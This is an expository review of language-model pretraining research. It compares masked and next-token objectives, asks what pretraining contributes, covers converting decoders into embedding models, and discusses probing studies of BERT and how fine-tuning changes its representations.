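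Models without attention can be worse at recalling earlier text even when their average loss matches a transformer's. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared three models with about a billion parameters each, trained on the same mix of data. The purely recurrent model and the transformer had roughly the same average loss. But on tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher, which means it typically gave the right token a probability 10 to 18% lower. It made up for this on nouns, verbs and other content words that weren't repeats. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) gives the poor recall of recurrent models as the reason large production models combine recurrent layers with attention.

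Li and Merrill found the same division in the 7-billion-parameter models. The hybrid predicted most kinds of words better than Olmo 3, but its advantage almost disappeared on long repeated sequences. In a test where the model had to close a bracket opened earlier, Olmo 3 had lower loss at every distance. The evidence for attention is therefore strongest where the model has to find a particular earlier token, such as when quoting a name or number from a long document, and a few attention layers seem to be enough for that.

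### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining could help in at least three ways:

- **Stored knowledge.** The weights may hold facts that the task's own data lacks, such as the capital of Norway.
- **Reusable computation.** The layers may have learned operations that work on texts about anything, such as matching a word with an earlier mention of the same thing.
- **An easier start for optimisation.** Training may make faster progress from the pretrained weights than from random ones, whatever the weights compute.

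Pretraining could help by storing knowledge, by giving fine-tuning an easier start, or by learning computation that other tasks can reuse. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If most of the benefit is stored knowledge, pretraining should need a large corpus. If it is an easier start, the benefit should shrink the longer a randomly initialised model trains. If it is reusable computation, frozen pretrained layers should help even with inputs unlike anything in pretraining.

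Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested the need for a large corpus. They pretrained a small ELECTRA model, with 14 million parameters, on nothing but the text of a task's training set, and then fine-tuned it on the same text with labels. They compared it with the standard ELECTRA model of that size, pretrained on Wikipedia and books:

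| Task | Task's own text | No pretraining | Pretrained on own text | Pretrained on Wikipedia and books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 139 MB | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 461 MB | 61.9 | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 19 MB | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |

The models pretrained on their own task's text did better than the standard model on 7 of 10 classification datasets, with 10 to 500 times less text. These models never saw the general corpus, so it can't have supplied any knowledge. Dai and Le had tried the same with short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes without success, but that collection was far smaller than any of these.

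The kind of text also mattered more than the amount. A model pretrained on the Yahoo questions and answers scored 79.5 on GLUE, about the same as the standard model's 79.4. One pretrained on 1.4 gigabytes of Amazon reviews scored only 66.1, and a randomly initialised model scored 53.2. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pretraining on music, code or sequences of meaningless symbols improved results on language tasks. Such data contains little or no information about the world or the meanings of English words, so the benefit must have come from something else.

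Part of the gain from pretraining probably came from easier optimisation. On PAWS, where the model must decide whether two sentences with similar words mean the same thing, the randomly initialised model stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. When it was first pretrained to spot replaced words in the same sentences, it reached 97.5% with the same labels. Krishna and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with 110 million parameters. Without pretraining it scored 31.8% on MNLI, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Yet Radford and colleagues' transformer of about the same size reached 75.7% on that task from random weights. The labels evidently contain enough information to do much better than chance, and RoBERTa's training had failed. Some of the apparent gain from pretraining therefore comes from avoiding failed training runs, as it did with Dai and Le's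 LSTMs.

Stored knowledge matters more for other tasks. On question answering, finding names and choosing plausible continuations, pretraining on the task's own text gave about 40 to 80% of the usual gain. A model with 14 million parameters can also store few facts, so it is a poor test of what a large corpus can add. GPT-3 answered most trivia questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, and those answers could only have come from its pretraining text. Krishna and colleagues themselves cite GPT-3's performance without examples as clear evidence that knowledge transfers.

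### From text to time series

Facts and word meanings are almost irrelevant to forecasting a series of numbers, such as hourly electricity demand. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), Roger, Legate and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to forecast such series. They rescaled each series, divided the range of values into 1,024 bins, and gave each bin one of the model's existing tokens, so the model could predict the next value much as it would predict the next word. They compared it with a model of the same architecture that started from random weights.

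The language-pretrained model learned faster and reached a lower error. The randomly initialised model needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same level. It eventually became competitive, and both models came to represent simple test signals in very similar ways, which suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining was faster learning.

Roger and colleagues traced the pretrained model's faster learning to the gradients, the directions in which each example would change the weights. They computed one gradient for each of 32 series and measured how well the directions agreed. In the pretrained model, the gradients agreed closely from the first step, so an update that helped with one series tended to help with the others. In the randomly initialised model, the gradients were nearly unrelated until between steps 64 and 256, and the loss did not begin to fall until then.

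This could be because pretrained weights are an easier starting point for training, or because the model reuses computation it learned in pretraining. Roger and colleagues say they haven't fully separated the effect of this learned structure from that of the starting weights' statistics, such as their typical size. Shuffling the numbers within each pretrained matrix before fine-tuning could separate the two, because it keeps the statistics but destroys the computation.

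Their experiment with frozen layers is better evidence for reuse. They trained only the input vectors and the output layer, and kept the layers in between fixed after language pretraining. This model still learned 2.3 times as fast as the randomly initialised one with every parameter trainable. It also did better than a model with frozen random layers, which suggests that what the layers had learned from text alone was useful for processing numbers.

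These results come from one model, one collection of time series and one way of turning numbers into tokens. Earlier studies disagree about whether language pretraining helps with forecasting. According to Roger and colleagues, some found little benefit and credited the transformer architecture or the conversion into tokens instead. Others found large gains when there was little training data or when the test series differed from the training series. In those conditions, a model has the least chance to learn the same computations from the series themselves.

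## Does next-token or masked-token training give better representations?

Devlin and colleagues designed BERT around the claim that understanding a word requires context from both sides. They thought GPT's causal mask, which hides everything to a token's right, was less than ideal for classifying whole sentences and could be very harmful for tasks that need a good vector for each word, such as finding an answer in a passage.

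ELMo had already combined a forward and a backward model, but Devlin and colleagues had three objections to doing this with transformers. Two models take twice as much compute as one. In question answering, a right-to-left model reads the passage before the question, so its vectors for the passage can't depend on the question. And the two models' outputs are combined only at the top, whereas every layer of BERT can use context from both sides.

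They tested the claim by pretraining versions of BERT Base on the same data with different objectives. These are the scores on held-out data:

| Pretraining | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens and next sentence | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked tokens only | 83.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Next token, causal mask | 82.1 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Next token, with an LSTM added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

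Training on next tokens instead of masked tokens lowered the score by only 0.5 points on film reviews but by 10.1 on SQuAD. However, the next-token model kept its causal mask during fine-tuning, because removing it then made the results worse. Its vectors therefore lacked right-hand context at test time too, regardless of what it had learned in pretraining. The last row gives an idea of how much this mattered. Adding a bidirectional LSTM with random initial weights recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points on SQuAD. It didn't help on MRPC, which has only 3,500 examples to train it with.

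T5's developers varied the mask and the objective separately. They compared an ordinary decoder with one whose input tokens attend in both directions, so that only the output is causal. Both had the same number of parameters:

| Attention within the input | Pretraining objective | GLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Next token | 73.8 | 53.8 |
| Causal | Span corruption | 74.7 | 61.1 |
| Bidirectional | Next token | 79.7 | 76.9 |
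| Bidirectional | Span corruption | 81.8 | 78.9 |

With next-token prediction, bidirectional attention added 5.9 points on GLUE and 23.1 on SQuAD. Changing the objective while keeping the causal mask added only 0.9 and 7.3. So much of the benefit people credited to masked-token prediction came from the bidirectional attention it makes possible. The objective still mattered in T5's final encoder-decoder design, where span corruption scored 83.3 on GLUE, compared with 79.6 for next-token prediction.

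### The same data, size and fine-tuning

By 2025, many of the best models for turning a text into a single vector were adapted decoders. They were much larger than typical encoders and had trained on much more text, so their success was weak evidence about the effect of the training objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, removed those differences. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text in the same order. For the masked models, they hid 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens.

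They then fine-tuned on 12 datasets with six learning rates and five random seeds, in over 15,000 runs. The average scores, with 40% masking for the masked models, were:

| Type of task | Next token, 210M | Masked, 210M | Next token, 610M | Masked, 610M | Next token, 1B | Masked, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 82.8 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Marking names | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
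| Question answering | 39.3 | 49.4 | 42.1 | 62.8 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Retrieval (search) | 72.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

Masked training gave better results overall, and its lead was by far the largest on question answering. At 610 million parameters that lead was 21 points, but nearly two thirds of it came from a single dataset, ReCoRD, where the masked model scored 39.9 and the next-token model 0.4. In ReCoRD, the model has to fill a blank in a statement with a name from a passage, which is close to the masked pretraining task. On SQuAD the lead was 8.3 points.

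The next-token models were competitive at marking names, perhaps because a name is often recognizable without much context on both sides. Their lead at 610 million parameters is not robust, though, since a masked model with 20% masking scored 92.8. No masking rate was best for every task. Heavy masking worked better for retrieval, where the largest model scored 82.0 with 50% masking and 79.2 with 20%.

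All of the models used bidirectional attention in fine-tuning, including those pretrained with a causal mask. This is fairer than BERT's test in that every model had access to the same context. But the next-token models had to learn to use the right-hand context during fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples. Their scores therefore depend on how quickly they adapted to the new mask as well as on what they learned in pretraining. On MNLI, as the models grew, the next-token models' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.5% and then fell to 71.9%, while the masked models' accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.4%. The next-token results look like a problem of adaptation, since it would be strange if a model with a billion parameters had learned less about language than one a fifth its size. Fine-tuning the same models with the causal mask left on would help to settle this, but the study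 didn't include those runs.

Next-token training was ahead of masked-token training early on. At 610 million parameters, after 5,000 of the 42,000 training steps, it led by 78.6 to 72.5 on classification and by 65.2 to 54.5 on retrieval. After 20,000 steps it was behind on both, and on question answering. It probably started faster because every position contributes to the next-token loss, compared with 40% of positions under masking.

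Devlin and colleagues reported that masked training overtakes left-to-right training "almost immediately", which may be consistent with the 2025 study. They measured only MNLI, and on that task the 2025 study's masked model took the lead somewhere between 12 and 24 billion tokens, which would be a tenth to a fifth of the way through BERT's pretraining.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that next-token models were less sensitive to the learning rate used in fine-tuning, which helps when trying several learning rates isn't practical.

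### Next-token training first, then masked

Since next-token training starts faster and masked training ends higher, it makes sense to try one after the other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this with the 610-million-parameter model and kept the total number of steps fixed:

| Share of next-token steps | Classifying texts | Marking names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
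| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using next-token training for the first quarter of steps beat masked training alone on all four types of task, mostly by less than a point. The larger margin on question answering again depends heavily on ReCoRD, where scores varied widely between random seeds. That margin would also have been smaller against a masked model with 20% masking, which scored 65.0. The more robust finding, in the fourth row, is that a final quarter of masked training fixed nearly all of a next-token model's weaknesses.

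They also took finished models of both kinds and trained each for 22,000 more steps, about 52 billion tokens, on masked-token prediction. The model first trained on next-token prediction then scored higher on classification (88.4 to 87.5), on recognizing names and, narrowly, on retrieval, but about a point lower on question answering.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) viewed such conversions less favourably. They trained Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differ only in training objective and attention mask. The encoders did better on classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. On MNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, while a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%.

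Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens. The converted decoders hardly improved on MNLI. They improved a good deal on retrieval but still scored slightly below the encoder with 400 million parameters, at 41.4 against 42.2. Weller and colleagues suspect that starting with next-token prediction looked good in the other study only because its early lead still affects results at a budget as small as 100 billion tokens.

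That may be right, but the two studies also converted their models to very different degrees. Ettin's 50 billion tokens were 2.5% of its pretraining, while the other study's 52 billion were about half. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted a model with only 2,000 steps, or 5% of its pretraining, it also fell short, scoring 47.9 on question answering against 63.6 for a masked model given the same extra steps. Both studies are consistent with a brief conversion not being enough. Neither ran the more decisive test, which would be to train a model on trillions of tokens, with next-token prediction for the first quarter and masking for the rest.

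Other Ettin models were converted in the opposite direction, from encoder to decoder, by further training on next-token prediction. At a billion parameters, the converted model solved 18.9% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 32.0% for the model trained as a decoder from the start. But it scored higher on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, with 37.0% against 27.0%. Masked training evidently helped with choosing an answer, even after the model had been trained to generate text, but not with working one out in several steps.

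### Turning a decoder into an encoder

Most people who need text vectors don't pretrain anything. They start from a decoder that a company has already trained at great expense. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, gave a recipe for converting one without labelled data:

1. Remove the causal mask.
2. Hide some tokens and train the model to recover them from both sides. The prediction for each hidden token comes from the vector one position earlier, because that is where a decoder normally predicts it.
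3. Train the model to give each sentence a distinctive vector. The model processes a sentence twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and learns to make the two results similar to each other and dissimilar to the vectors of other sentences.

The third step is an example of contrastive training. Its usual loss for a text a with a matching text a′ is

L = −log [exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σ_b exp(s(a, b)/τ)]

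where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the match and all the non-matching texts in the batch. Here a and a′ are the same sentence. Models for search use a question and a passage that answers it.

BehnamGhader and colleagues trained only small added matrices (LoRA), for 1,000 steps in each of the last two stages. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this took less than five hours on one graphics processor. The table gives average scores on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 datasets for text vectors:

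| Stage | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Causal mask removed, no training | 30.6 | 46.9 |
| After training on hidden tokens | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| After contrastive training | 56.2 | 56.8 |

BERT scored 38.3, and 45.5 after the same kind of contrastive training. Removing the causal mask severely harmed Llama and most of the other decoders tested, so the short fine-tuning in the 2025 study is a concern. Mistral was an exception. The last two steps used text from Wikipedia, which the decoders had presumably already seen, so BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that these steps taught the models little beyond how to use later tokens and how to summarize a sentence. On this account, next-token pretraining had already produced most of the useful information, but in vectors poorly arranged for comparing texts.

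Removing the causal mask from decoders is now common. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a family of converted decoders with 480 million to 10 billion parameters, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports that the change substantially improved models that search images of document pages. Some developers skip masked-token training and go straight to contrastive training. *BidirLM* (2026) warns against this for models that will later be fine-tuned, because masked-token training proved critical in its comparisons.

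*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether converted decoders do well because of next-token prediction or because of the scale of their pretraining. It compares three models at each of two sizes, in English and in Japanese: an encoder and a decoder pretrained from scratch on 10 or 20 billion tokens, and a decoder already pretrained on about 10 trillion. All three received the same contrastive training with bidirectional attention. At a billion parameters, the average English scores were 54.8 for the new encoder, 52.9 for the new decoder and 57.6 for the decoder with the long pretraining. The models ranked in the same order at both sizes and in both languages.

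So the converted decoders' lead comes largely from pretraining that someone else had already done. The amount of pretraining alone doesn't explain the lead, since a model pretrained on 100 billion tokens did about as well after conversion as one pretrained on 18 trillion. Okada and colleagues recommend converting a pretrained model when one is available and otherwise training an encoder from scratch.

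Their result seems to conflict with the early lead of next-token training in the 2025 study, which occurred at similar amounts of data. The longer contrastive training probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, since any extra time it gave Okada's decoders to adapt to the new mask should have helped them rather than the encoders. The encoders and decoders also differed in some details of their layers, which may explain part of it.

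### Predicting vectors instead of words

Both objectives reward a model for finding the exact word. If the hidden word is "film", a model that expected "movie" pays for it, although the difference rarely matters to a reader. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, tried to reduce this pressure by adding a second task to masked-token prediction. The model also has to predict the vectors of hidden stretches of text, as computed by a slowly updated copy of itself that sees the whole text. This idea comes from image models, where it goes by the name of joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The combined loss is

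L = λ · L_vector + (1 − λ) · L_mask

where L_vector is one minus the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors, and training adjusts λ along with the weights.

The combination spread its vectors more evenly over the available directions than masked training alone did. A probe was also less accurate at identifying which words a text contained, at 66% against 75% on film-review sentences. But linear classifiers on the frozen vectors did no better overall, scoring 67.6% against 68.7% on those sentences and 50.8% against 51.4% on MNLI.

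We can't conclude much from these encoders because they are weak. Each was trained for three passes over a modest corpus on a single graphics processor, whereas Saunshi and colleagues had reached 87.5% on film-review sentences with a frozen GPT-2. Learning λ during training is also questionable, because shifting weight to the smaller of the two losses lowers the total even if it doesn't improve the vectors.

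### Writing text with a masked objective

Ordinary masked models are bad at generating text because they have learned to fill a few gaps in otherwise complete text. Masked diffusion models avoid this problem by training with anywhere from a few to all of the tokens hidden. To answer a prompt, such a model starts with a row of mask tokens, predicts them all at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions, and repeats this for the rest.

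Filling several gaps at once is fast, but the words may not fit together. In "The film was ___ ___", both "very dull" and "a bore" would work, but a model that predicts the two words independently may produce "very bore". Keeping fewer words in each round avoids such clashes but is slower.

*A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, performs comparably to Llama 3 8B. Commercial models such as Mercury and Gemini Diffusion reportedly generate thousands of tokens per second. The survey also lists richer representations among the expected advantages of diffusion models, because attention runs in both directions, but this is a common belief rather than the result of a controlled comparison. Several diffusion models with about 7 billion parameters, including Dream, started from the weights of next-token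 models to reduce the training needed.

### Why next-token models dominate anyway

Nearly all large language models are decoders, mainly because people want models that write, even if masked training usually gives better vectors at the same size and with the same data. A decoder needs no special procedure to generate text, and it can store the keys and values of earlier tokens as it goes. To generate text with the Ettin encoders, Weller and colleagues had to append three mask tokens, fill in the first, and repeat.

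A decoder also needs no task head or separate fine-tuning for each task, so a developer can spread the cost of a very large training run over many uses. And it learns from every position in its training text, which makes efficient use of the computation.

Learning from examples in the prompt doesn't seem to depend on next-token training, though it is sometimes counted as another of its advantages. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that predicts each answer from the preceding examples with one that predicts a hidden answer from all the others. It proves upper bounds on error that shrink at the same rate for both. In experiments where the models had to infer a mathematical function from examples, a masked model did about as well as a next-token model similar to GPT-2. These tasks are small and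 artificial, so the results may not hold for language.

Decoders' popularity has since added to their lead. BehnamGhader and colleagues cite the tools and well-tested training recipes developed for decoders, and decoders' ability to follow instructions, which is useful when one embedding model has to serve many tasks. Encoders are still widely used for tasks that don't require generating text. BERT Base had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat the converted decoders, with 7 billion or more parameters, that led that year's embedding rankings, but developers had trained hardly any encoders with even 3 billion.

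## What do pretrained representations contain, and what does fine-tuning do to them?

Frozen BERT vectors worked almost as well as fine-tuned ones for finding names, but a task score doesn't show what information the vectors contain. Researchers study this with probes, small classifiers that predict one property of a text from a frozen model's vectors.

To probe for parts of speech, one runs sentences with known labels through the model, takes each word's vector h from some layer, and trains a classifier such as

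p(label) = softmax(Ah + b)

Only A and b change in training. If the probe then labels words in new sentences correctly, that layer's vectors contain part-of-speech information that a simple classifier can use.

The main objection is that the probe may have learned the task itself. It trains on many labelled examples, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognize each word could simply memorize a label for it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 real ones and used it for that word in every sentence. A probe can learn such a control task only by memorizing. They called the difference between the real and the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. On the first LSTM layer of ELMo, they found:

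| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real labels, but it could memorize almost anything, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because its vectors make the word easier to recognize.

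Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

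A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. A probe could do this just by inferring a state's position in the text, because success rates differ between positions. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

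### From word to sentence in BERT

Attention can give one word different vectors, as the earlier "bank" example showed. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) measured how far this happens in BERT Base. Its probes had to recognize 34 classes of meaning, such as organization for "Apple" in "Apple stock rises" and food in "Apple juice is healthy". They reached an F1 of almost 85%. Scores rose with each layer, most steeply near the bottom and only slightly in the top two layers. Most of the useful context lay within five words on either side of the word.

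Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked at where other kinds of information become available in BERT Large. Their probes received only the vectors of the words to be labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. One probe had access to the lookup-table vectors alone, the next to those and the first layer, and so on to the top. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

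Δ_ℓ = score_ℓ − score_{ℓ−1}

and the average layer, weighted by these gains, estimates where BERT resolves a task. Tenney and colleagues also recorded how much weight a probe with access to every layer gave to each one. Both measures put the tasks in the same order:

1. parts of speech
2. phrases
3. grammatical links between words
4. semantic roles (who did what to whom)
5. coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing)

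Older language-processing software performed roughly these steps in the same order, but as separate programs, while BERT's steps overlap much more. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. Many examples were easy enough to get right using only the first few layers.

The order doesn't hold for every sentence, either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT Base identified the role of "toronto" before they correctly identified what kind of name it was. On the early layers, they labelled it as a city. The label changed to an organization, in this case a sports team, once the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being "smoked".

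### Syntax trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether word vectors encode the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency tree represents this structure by linking each word except one to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one link apart, because it was the chef who was out of food.

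The probe consists of a single matrix B, which defines a squared distance between the vectors of words i and j:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

Hewitt and Manning trained B so that these squared distances came close to the distances in trees drawn by people. For a new sentence, they connected all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of the true links this recovered:

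| Source of the distances | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to its neighbour | 48.9% |
| ELMo's vectors for words without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an LSTM with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| BERT Base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT Large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The probe can't have learned to parse by itself, because with the same training it recovered far fewer links from the random LSTM, which can mix information between words just as ELMo's LSTM can. The syntax also takes up a small part of the vectors. BERT Large's vectors have 1,024 components, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain. Hewitt and Manning point out that a larger probe would almost certainly parse better, but would test a much less specific claim about how the vectors are arranged.

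### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Information can be present without affecting anything the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting the information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT Base's final vectors, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. For one direction, given by a vector w of length 1, this means

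h ← h − (w · h)w

They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

With the words visible in the input, BERT originally predicted about 94% of them correctly. After the deletions, the results were:

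| Deleted property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link type | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases quite accurately, but deleting that information did not make word prediction worse. BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the top layer. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much deleting it hurt word prediction.

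Elazar and colleagues' evidence is strongest for parts of speech. Deleting part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than deleting random directions, and supplying the correct part of speech again, with some retraining of the output layer, restored it. When the words were masked, as they mostly are in pretraining, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random deletion. They also concluded that grammatical links are important, but their experiment supports this only weakly because it removed nearly the whole vector, and random deletion was almost as harmful.

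### Why the last layer is often not the best

BERT's top layers added little to word meaning, and its syntax was clearest in the middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on practical tasks. It compared text vectors from every layer of several language models, including transformers and a state-space model, on 32 tasks from the MTEB benchmark. Middle layers often did better than the last one, by up to 16%.

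The pretraining objective probably explains this. A language model's last vector has to produce scores for words, so the top layers can discard whatever doesn't help with that prediction. In "The film was", the final vector for "was" has to give high scores to words like "dull" and "wonderful", and it needs to represent "was" itself only as far as that helps the prediction. A middle layer still has to supply information to all the layers above it. This fits the earlier result that a model using frozen BERT features found names better when the features came from the top four layers than from the last layer alone.

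### What fine-tuning changes in BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT Base separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, and then trained new probes on each of the resulting models. The table shows the original F1 scores and how far the other models' scores were above or below them:

| Probe | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
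|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrases | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Relations between names | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Fine-tuning removed little of this information. Most of the losses were small compared with the gap between pretrained and random weights, and fine-tuning the same model twice could shift a score by 0.7 points. Even on the random model, the probes scored about 84 on parts of speech, which indicates how much they could do without pretraining.

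Merchant and colleagues found this retention surprising because other studies had shown fine-tuned models ignoring syntax and relying on shortcuts, such as judging entailment by how many words two sentences share. The probes suggest that such a model still has the syntactic information but can leave it unused, as BERT's top layer did with phrase boundaries.

Representational similarity analysis showed where fine-tuning had changed the vectors. The analysis measured how similar each pair of 5,000 tokens was in one layer of the pretrained model, did the same for the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the tokens have kept the same arrangement. The bottom layers changed very little on any task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84. Fine-tuning on SQuAD left the first seven of the twelve layers largely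 unchanged, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the network from layer 4 or 5 upwards.

Merchant and colleagues then froze the lower layers during fine-tuning to see how many had to change. Performance on MNLI held up as long as the last two layers were trained, while performance on SQuAD dropped significantly when three or fewer were. Parsing performance fell with even fewer layers frozen. They also removed layers from the top and found that a three-layer BERT did about as well on MNLI as the full model, so most MNLI examples don't seem to need many layers of processing.

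Pretrained BERT already encodes syntax trees well, but the structural probe recovered only about 80% of the links in those trees from BERT Base, so fine-tuning for parsing still had a lot to improve. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar difference between other tasks. Fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging, which needs an answer for every word, changed the upper layers strongly, while fine-tuning for a sentence-level task like paraphrase classification changed them less.

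Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD also changed the vectors for examples from the same dataset much more than those for Wikipedia sentences. Merchant and colleagues saw room for improvement here, because a model that changes its behaviour only on text like the fine-tuning data may not apply what it has learned to other text.

### Moving the labels apart

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how examples with different labels are arranged in the vector space. They grouped the examples into non-overlapping clusters, each with a single label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels.

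In a tiny BERT with two layers, questions of 50 types formed 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after, and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. In BERT Base, the labels of four other tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, so a classifier could have separated them without any change to the vectors. Fine-tuning still moved the clusters further apart. One reason may be that the loss, −log p, keeps shrinking as the correct label's probability p approaches 1, so wider gaps can lower the loss even when every example is already classified correctly.

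The clusters kept much of their original layout. In the higher layers of BERT Base, the distances between them still had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the distances before fine-tuning. What changed depended on the task. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the model on different tasks and then tested how well a new classifier could label the functions of prepositions:

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on preposition functions |
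|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.8% |
| Preposition functions | 89.6% |
| Preposition roles, a related task | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so fine-tuning on it moved their representations closer together, but the other task needs them farther apart. Fine-tuning can therefore make some information harder to use, even though Merchant and colleagues generally found small losses.

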